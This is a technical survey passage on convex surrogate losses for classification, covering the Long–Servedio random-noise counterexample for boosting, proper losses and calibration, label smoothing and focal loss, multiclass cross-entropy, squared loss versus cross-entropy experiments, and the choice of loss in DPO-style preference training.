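Random label flips can make a convex loss fail, even without an adversary. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, study boosting methods that minimise a convex, decreasing, continuously differentiable loss with ℓ'(0) < 0 and a limit of zero, such as AdaBoost's exponential loss or the logistic loss. For every such loss and every flip rate η between 0 and ½, they construct four training examples that some linear classifier labels correctly, but the classifier that minimises the loss under random flips gets half of them wrong.

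All four examples have the clean label +1. One lies at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ). The weights (1, 0) classify them all correctly. With a flip rate of 10 per cent, γ = 0.03 and the logistic loss, however, the best weights are about (2.60, 6.10):

| Input | Copies | Score with (2.60, 6.10) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.60 |
| (0.03, −0.03) | 2 | −0.105 |
| (0.03, 0.15) | 1 | 0.99 |

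A large first weight incurs a high loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0). Because this keeps the first weight small, the other points can gain margin mainly through the second weight. The point at (0.03, 0.15) pulls that weight up more strongly than the two copies at (0.03, −0.03) pull it down. The resulting average loss is 0.555, compared with 0.580 for the best weight vector that is a multiple of (1, 0).

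The failure requires γ to be small relative to the noise rate. At a flip rate of 3 per cent and the same γ, the logistic minimiser classifies all four examples correctly, so the construction needs a smaller γ. This agrees with the bounds of order OPT/γ₀ above, which are useless once the noise rate exceeds the distance to the boundary. Long and Servedio show that neither early stopping nor a limit on the total size of the weights prevents the failure.

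### Replies to the boosting result

Some replies change the loss. If ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant k, as it is for the sigmoid and linear losses, flipping labels at random with probability η < 1/2 turns the average loss L into (1 − 2η)L + ηk, which has the same minimiser. On the four examples, the linear loss gives the direction (1 + 3γ, 3γ), which classifies all of them correctly at any flip rate below one half. But the linear loss can fail even on clean data, as in the three-group example of Long and Servedio, so its resistance to noise means only that flips do no further harm.

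The squared loss has a similar limitation. Random label flips multiply its best weights by 1 − 2η without changing their direction. On the four examples with γ = 0.03, those weights are about (1.08, 3.58) when no labels are flipped, and they already misclassify the two copies at (0.03, −0.03).

*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support a non-convex method, BrownBoost, under random flips.

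Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the linear model instead. They show that it persists for a wider family of losses, including ones that treat the two classes differently. They also give a boosting algorithm that uses the same convex losses to train decision trees and other richer models, and prove that it learns the right predictions on the four examples at any flip rate below one half. This fits calibration theory, since a model that can set each score separately gives every input the score log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 at a flip rate of 10 per cent, and all the signs are correct. Long and Servedio made a similar observation in 2010, and noted that boosting methods that build branching programs tolerate random flips.

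The reply is convincing for random noise on data that the training set covers completely, which is the setting of the original theorem. It is less convincing when an adversary corrupts the labels, because a flexible model can learn labels that are consistently wrong in some region.

Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, address arbitrary flips and finite training sets. Their method, RMBoost, minimises the worst error rate over all distributions on which the average of y h(x), for each base classifier h, stays within λ of its training value. This reduces to a linear program. Writing s(x) for the weighted vote of the base classifiers, it minimises

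½ − average of y s(x) + λ · (sum of the absolute weights),

subject to −½ ≤ s(x) ≤ ½ at every input. Apart from the penalty, this is a linear loss with bounded scores, so neither a confident mistake nor a very large correct margin can dominate training.

Their main bound compares the trained classifier with the one the same method would learn from unlimited clean data. The error rate rises by at most (2P + λ + sampling error) · D, plus an optimisation error, where P is the share of wrong labels and D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' weights. If P = 0.05 and D = 1, the wrong labels add at most 10 percentage points. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to flip, but D can be large, which makes the bound weak. The bound is for a randomised classifier that predicts the two labels with probabilities ½ ± s(x). Predicting the sign of s(x) instead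 can at most double the error rate.

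## Binary cross-entropy compared with other surrogates

| Loss | Convex and twice differentiable | Decreasing | 1-Lipschitz | Positive slope at 0 | Slope at most 1/z for z ≥ 1 | Self-bounding | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | exponential |
| Hinge | no (corner at 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | zero above 1 |
| Perceptron | no (corner at 0) | yes | yes | no (corner) | yes | no | zero above 0 |
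| Squared hinge | no (second derivative jumps at 1) | yes | no | yes | yes | no | zero above 1 |
| Exponential | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | exponential |
| Squared | yes | no | no | yes | yes (never positive there) | no | rises |
| Linear | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | falls without limit |
| Sigmoid | no (not convex) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | exponential |

Of the losses in the table, only the logistic loss satisfies all five conditions. The hinge, exponential, linear and sigmoid losses each fail one, each for a different reason. The conditions are assumptions that particular proofs rely on, so failing one does not prove that a loss trains badly.

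Other proofs require properties that the logistic loss lacks. For separable training data and a network with one hidden layer of smooth, strictly increasing units such as the softplus, Liang and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the training loss classifies all the training examples correctly. Their theorem covers losses such as max(1 − z, 0)⁴, whose slope is exactly zero above some margin and nonzero below it. It does not cover the logistic loss, whose slope is never zero.

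The conclusion fails for the logistic loss as well. If a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its output weights and output bias by a number slightly above 1 raises every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so the gradient there cannot be zero. Any point with zero gradient therefore has training errors. This is not a problem in practice, since training can reach zero errors and continue to change the weights.

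### Reading a probability from the score

The conditions leave out whether the best score reveals how likely the label is. Suppose the label at an input is +1 with probability q. Setting the derivative of the expected loss, qℓ(s) + (1 − q)ℓ(−s), to zero gives

q = −ℓ'(−s) / (−ℓ'(s) − ℓ'(−s)).

Reid and Williamson (2009) prove in *Composite Binary Losses* that this formula is the only consistent way to turn the scores of a differentiable margin loss into probabilities, except where the loss is flat. For the logistic loss, the two slopes are 1 / (1 + exp(s)) and 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which add up to 1, so the formula returns the sigmoid function.

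| Loss | Probability of label +1 at score s | At s = 0.5 | At s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Exponential | 1 / (1 + exp(−2s)) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Squared | (1 + s)/2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Squared hinge | (1 + s)/2, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

With the squared loss, converting a score to a probability can give a value such as 1.5, because a model's scores can fall outside the range −1 to 1. For the linear and sigmoid losses, the formula for converting scores to probabilities gives one half at every score. Their expected loss has no finite minimiser unless the two labels are equally likely, so minimising it shows only which label is more likely.

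The hinge loss also discards the probability, since its best score is 1 whether q is 0.51 or 0.99. Reid and Williamson show this with the smoothed hinge loss that Mahdavi and colleagues studied, which approaches the hinge loss as its parameter γ grows. (Reid and Williamson print the limit as the parameter going to zero.) At γ = 1, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.57. At γ = 10, it corresponds to 0.502, and all the probabilities from 0.53 to 0.89 lie between the scores 0.8 and 1.2, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the probability.

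### Proper losses

Statisticians call a loss on a reported probability p proper if reporting p = q minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic loss, −log p for the label +1 and −log(1 − p) for the label −1, is strictly proper. The derivative of its expected value is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)),

which is zero only at p = q.

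The derivative of any differentiable proper loss has the form (p − q) w(p), where w is a nonnegative weight function. The logarithmic loss has w(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), and half the squared error, (1 − p)²/2 for the label +1, has w(p) = 1. Reid and Williamson describe a proper loss as a mixture of simple decision problems, each with a threshold c and a weight w(c). In each problem, a report on the wrong side of c incurs a loss of c if the label is −1 and 1 − c if it is +1.

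These thresholds matter when the two kinds of error have different costs. If deleting a legitimate email is 19 times as bad as letting spam through, a filter should delete a message only when its probability of being spam exceeds 0.95. A filter trained with logistic loss can do this by moving its cut-off from a score of 0 to log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The weight function of the logarithmic loss is 21 at a probability of 0.95 and 4 at 0.5.

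The hinge loss has all its weight at one half, as the zero-one loss does, and therefore none at 0.95. The weight function is the negative second derivative of the lowest expected loss C\*(q), and for the hinge loss C\*(q) is 2 min(q, 1 − q), two straight lines that meet at one half. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss on probabilities is classification-calibrated at every threshold exactly when it is strictly proper.

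If scores can be any real number, a convex loss cannot have a weight function that vanishes at both 0 and 1. No convex proper loss is robust to random label flips, which is consistent with Long and Servedio's result on boosting.

Properness guarantees correct probabilities only when the loss is minimized over all functions with unlimited data. When a linear classifier is trained with logistic loss on separable data, its scores grow without limit, so its probabilities approach 0 and 1 even if the true ones do not. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the scores by a positive number fitted on held-out data, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

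### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one. With smoothing of 0.1 and two classes, the right class gets the target 0.95 and the wrong class 0.05, so the loss is

0.95 log(1 + exp(−z)) + 0.05 log(1 + exp(z)) = log(1 + exp(−z)) + 0.05z.

The added term, 0.05z, is linear, so the loss stays convex. As z increases, the loss falls at the logistic loss's rate minus 0.05, so it reaches its minimum at z = log 19 ≈ 2.94 and rises above that. Because the loss rises in both directions from this minimum, a linear classifier has a finite best weight vector even on separable data.

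The smoothed loss is also the average logistic loss when each label flips with probability 0.05, so smoothing a clean data set has the same effect on the minimiser as adding random label noise. On Long and Servedio's four examples with γ = 0.03, the linear classifier that minimises the logistic loss misclassifies half of the examples when labels flip at a rate of 10 per cent. Smoothing of 0.2 gives the same objective, and therefore the same classifier, even though every label is correct.

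Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of the probability assigned to the wrong label. Its designers introduced it for object detection, where background examples greatly outnumber the objects. With exponent 2 and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the loss is −(1 − p)² log p, and its slope is

(1 − p)² · [(1 − p) − 2p log p].

| Margin | Logistic slope | Slope with smoothing of 0.1 | Focal slope |
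|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.948 | 1.022 |
| −2.8 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 1.129 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.043 | 0.0000009 |

The focal slope exceeds 1 at every margin below about −1.63 and peaks near −2.8. At margins below the peak it falls back towards 1, so the loss is not convex there. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, notes that focal loss is classification-calibrated but needs a correction before its outputs are probabilities. Reid and Williamson's formula gives this correction for two classes. For example, the sigmoid of a score of 1 is 0.73, but that score minimises the expected focal loss when the label's probability is 0.94.

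The two modifications forfeit different theorems:

| Result | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every stationary point of a linear classifier is a global minimum | kept | lost |
| Generalisation bound through the Lipschitz constant | kept | kept, with constant 1.13 |
| Error bound for SGD-trained networks (Frei and colleagues) | lost | lost as stated, but the proof still works |
| Fast convergence through self-bounding | lost | lost, because the proofs also use convexity |
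| Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction | lost | kept |

With label smoothing, the proof of the network theorem fails at the step from slope risk to error rate. Suppose 90 per cent of examples have very large margins and the other 10 per cent have a margin of zero. The slope is close to −0.05 for each example in the first group and 0.45 for each in the second, so the average slope is almost zero although the error rate is 10 per cent.

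Focal loss does better here because its slope is at least 0.298 in magnitude on every misclassified example, and the network proof needs only such a lower bound. Dividing the loss by 1.13 restores the Lipschitz condition, and the resulting bound on the error rate is about 1.9 times the logistic one. The maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues does not assume convexity, and focal loss has an exponential tail like exp(−3z).

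### More than two classes

With K classes, softmax cross-entropy is a function of the score vector. If y is the correct class, it equals

log(1 + Σ exp(−(s_y − s_k))),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k. The differences s_y − s_k play the part of margins, one for each wrong class. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) uses the loss's convexity in the scores.

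Multiclass cross-entropy is also convex and Lipschitz in the scores, with Lipschitz constant √2. The requirement that the loss be decreasing now applies to each margin s_y − s_k, where y is the correct class and k is any wrong class, and cross-entropy satisfies it.

The slope at zero has a counterpart in 1 − p_y, the probability given to all the wrong classes together. On an error, some wrong class scores at least as high as y, so p_y is at most one half. Hence

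error rate ≤ 2 · (average of 1 − p_y),

with the same factor of 2 as in the binary case. The bound is looser with many classes. Among ten classes, a model that gives 0.28 to the correct one and 0.08 to each of the others predicts correctly but contributes 0.72 to the average.

The condition on correctly classified points becomes a limit on the inner product of the scores with the negative gradient. Since the loss is convex and nonnegative, and equals log K when all scores are zero, the tangent argument gives

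Σ s_k · (−∂ℓ/∂s_k) ≤ log K.

The limit is 0.69 for two classes and 6.9 for 1,000, and it controls the growth of the weights as in the two-class proof. The other half of that proof shows that the weights grow in the direction of a good classifier. This half is harder to extend, so the multiclass theorem of Emmanouilidis and colleagues restricts the leak of the activation.

Strict properness also extends to problems with more than two classes. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) lists cross-entropy and the Brier score as examples of strictly proper losses for language models, which choose among thousands of possible next tokens. The Brier score corresponds to the squared distance between the predicted and true probability vectors.

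### Squared loss against cross-entropy

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, tested the squared loss, which fails two of the five conditions. They took networks and settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, switched to the squared loss, and readjusted the learning rate. Averaged over five runs, the squared loss did as well as cross-entropy or better in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task in language, speech and vision.

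| Task and model | Classes | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection, LSTM with convolutions, accuracy | 2 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Paraphrase detection, BERT, accuracy | 2 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Film-review sentiment, BERT, accuracy | 2 | 94.0 | 93.9 |
| Speech recognition (Librispeech), VGG with BLSTM, word error rate | 1,000 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50, accuracy | 1,000 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
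| ImageNet photographs, EfficientNet, accuracy | 1,000 | 74.6 | 77.0 |

Ten of the combinations have two classes, so their cross-entropy is binary. The squared loss did better on six of them, tied on three and did worse on one. Nearly all of its lead comes from the three combinations on paraphrase detection, a task with only 3,700 training pairs, where it gained 0.8 to 3.8 points. On the other seven, the losses differ by at most 0.3 points. The results are strong evidence that cross-entropy has no large advantage on such tasks, and weaker evidence that the squared loss is better.

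To train with the squared loss, Hui and Belkin had to remove the softmax, which appeared to slow training, and rescale the loss on tasks with 42 or more classes. With 1,000 classes, they raised the target for the correct class from 1 to 30 and multiplied that class's term in the loss by 15.

*Technical Report MEG2text* (November 2026) describes a system that decodes words from magnetic recordings of brain activity. The researchers froze the network's features and trained only the final word classifier, so only the loss differed. In testing, the true word was among the ten leading candidates 2.77 percentage points more often with cross-entropy than with the squared loss (95 per cent interval 0.83 to 4.43). Frozen features may explain part of the contrast with Hui and Belkin, because a classifier that cannot adapt its features has less freedom to set the scores of different inputs separately.

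With wrong labels, other losses can win. Sarkar trained small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, with five random seeds per loss. When all the labels were correct, cross-entropy reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, and a quadratic proper loss reached 96.7. With 40 per cent of the training labels replaced at random, the accuracies were:

| Loss | Accuracy | Average negative log-probability of the true class |
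|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.6% | 0.246 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.4% | 0.244 |
| Mean absolute error | 92.6% | 0.266 |
| Quadratic proper loss | 92.1% | 0.684 |
| Cross-entropy | 91.5% | 0.762 |

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second cross-entropy term with label and prediction swapped, and generalised cross-entropy interpolates between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. The best and worst accuracies differ by about 2 points, or eight test images, and the standard deviations across seeds are just as large. Sarkar calls the comparison descriptive because the paired test he used cannot reach conventional significance with five seeds.

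The gap in the last column is much larger, and properness helps to explain it. A strictly proper loss trains the model to estimate the probability of the training label, which is correct only 60 per cent of the time here. The model's typical probability for the true class was exp(−0.762), or 0.47, which is a poor estimate for a clean test set but a reasonable one for the noisy labels.

### Training language models on human preferences

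Developers also choose among logistic, hinge and squared losses when they train a language model on human judgements. A person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat this as binary classification. Let ρ be the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's under the trained model, minus the same log-ratio under a fixed reference model. The training loss is the average of ℓ(βρ), where β > 0 is a setting and βρ is the margin.

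| Loss | Method | Curvature divided by slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) | 0.5 |
| Squared | IPO | 1 |
| Hinge | SLiC (without its extra likelihood term) | 0 |
| Exponential | none before 2024 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | none before 2024 | 1 |

Tang and colleagues require a positive slope at zero, the same condition that makes a convex loss classification-calibrated. Near ρ = 0 the loss is approximately

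ℓ(0) + ℓ'(0)βρ + ½ℓ''(0)β²ρ².

The second term raises ρ, and the third keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The strength of the third term relative to the second is β times the number in the last column, so the logistic loss should need about twice the β of the squared loss to keep the model equally close.

The tail of the loss matters once the margin ρ is large. If people always prefer the same response, the logistic loss keeps raising that response's probability, while the hinge loss stops at a margin of 1 and the squared loss pulls larger margins back toward 1.

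Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with each loss for 20,000 steps at many values of β, and judged the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, and the peak win rates were about equal. The squared and squared hinge losses peaked near β = 1 and the others near β = 10. The losses' tails explain this grouping better than their expansions at zero, because the expansions group the exponential loss with the squared loss. In a second test, a PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries, and the choice of β again mattered more than the choice of loss.

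*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link between the logistic and hinge losses. SimPO, the method it started from, applies the logistic loss to M, the difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses, without a reference model. RePO replaces the logistic loss with max(γ − M, 0), where γ is a target between 0 and 1. As SimPO's scaling factor β grows, the logistic weighting approaches the hinge's cut-off at γ. SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10, and RePO was comparable to SimPO at large β, with win rates of 51.1 per cent for Llama3-8B and 66.6 per cent for Gemma2-9B on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. By step 400, 58 per cent of the pairs had zero slope and no longer affected training.

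In these experiments, raising the target γ helped up to a point. At γ = 0 the RePO loss is the perceptron loss, which is not calibrated, but the paper attributes the weak results at small γ to the cut-off discarding too many pairs.

In DPO, the margin ρ can be positive even when the model prefers the worse response. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the comparison with the reference model can set a negative target. Suppose the log-ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is −5 under the reference model and −2 under the trained model. Then ρ is 3, and with β = 1 the logistic loss is only 0.049, although the trained model still gives the worse response 7.4 times the probability of the better one. A hinge loss would have the same problem, because it comes from the definition of ρ.

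Later work also allows non-convex losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses non-convex losses with ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) constant, to reduce the damage from wrong preference labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) allows quasi-convex losses, which never fall after rising, and argues that every loss of this general form has unavoidable limitations. The logistic loss remains in use. For example, the developers of the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trained it with DPO, which uses this loss, and tuned β, the learning rate and the batch size.

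### Where the conditions predict the outcome

Most of Hui and Belkin's results contradict the table at the start of this section, which would rank the squared loss well below the logistic loss. The conditions are better at predicting which settings a loss works in.

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, studied how far one can raise the learning rate as a network gets wider. With standard initialisation and one learning rate for all layers, wide networks can produce very large scores after a single SGD step. The gradient of the squared loss grows with the scores, so training diverges unless the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width. The gradient of cross-entropy stays bounded because the loss is Lipschitz, and deep networks remain stable at rates proportional to 1/√n. Increasing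 the width from 1,024 to 16,384 then requires a rate 16 times smaller with the squared loss and 4 times smaller with cross-entropy.

The larger rate, of order 1/√n, also lets the hidden layers of a very wide network continue to learn, whereas at rates of order 1/n they hardly change during training. In experiments with eight-layer networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, cross-entropy clearly beat the squared loss under standard initialisation. The gap was much smaller under the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which sets each layer's initial weights and learning rate according to the width. Haas and colleagues suggest reconsidering the squared loss under such schemes.

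Applying the squared loss after the softmax removes the large gradients, but a confident mistake then contributes almost nothing to the gradient. With two classes, the slope of the loss (1 − p)² is, in magnitude, 2p(1 − p)², which is the logistic slope multiplied by 2p(1 − p). At a margin of −5 this is 0.013, about 75 times smaller than the logistic slope. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds the same extra factor, proportional to p(1 − p), for any number of classes and proves that it slows learning. This supports Hui and Belkin's decision to remove the softmax.

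A network can be trained with a linear loss by accident. *Towards Robust Training in NNGPT AutoML Pipeline* (2026) compared three losses across many network designs, and cross-entropy had the highest mean accuracy and the lowest variance. Another of the three, the negative log-likelihood, is designed for log-probabilities and equals cross-entropy when the network outputs them. Its results varied more on designs that output raw scores. With raw scores, the loss is minus the correct class's score, so, like the linear loss, it can keep falling without limit however well the network already classifies.

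The evidence on the hinge loss is mixed. It matched the logistic loss in preference training, where the model had already learned most of what it needed. *MCEL* (2026) reports that in quantised networks, which store their weights at low precision, a modified hinge loss gave substantially lower accuracy than cross-entropy and training often failed to converge. None of the five conditions predicts that failure. The hinge loss violates only the condition requiring a second derivative, which the network proof does not use, and that proof does not cover low-precision weights.
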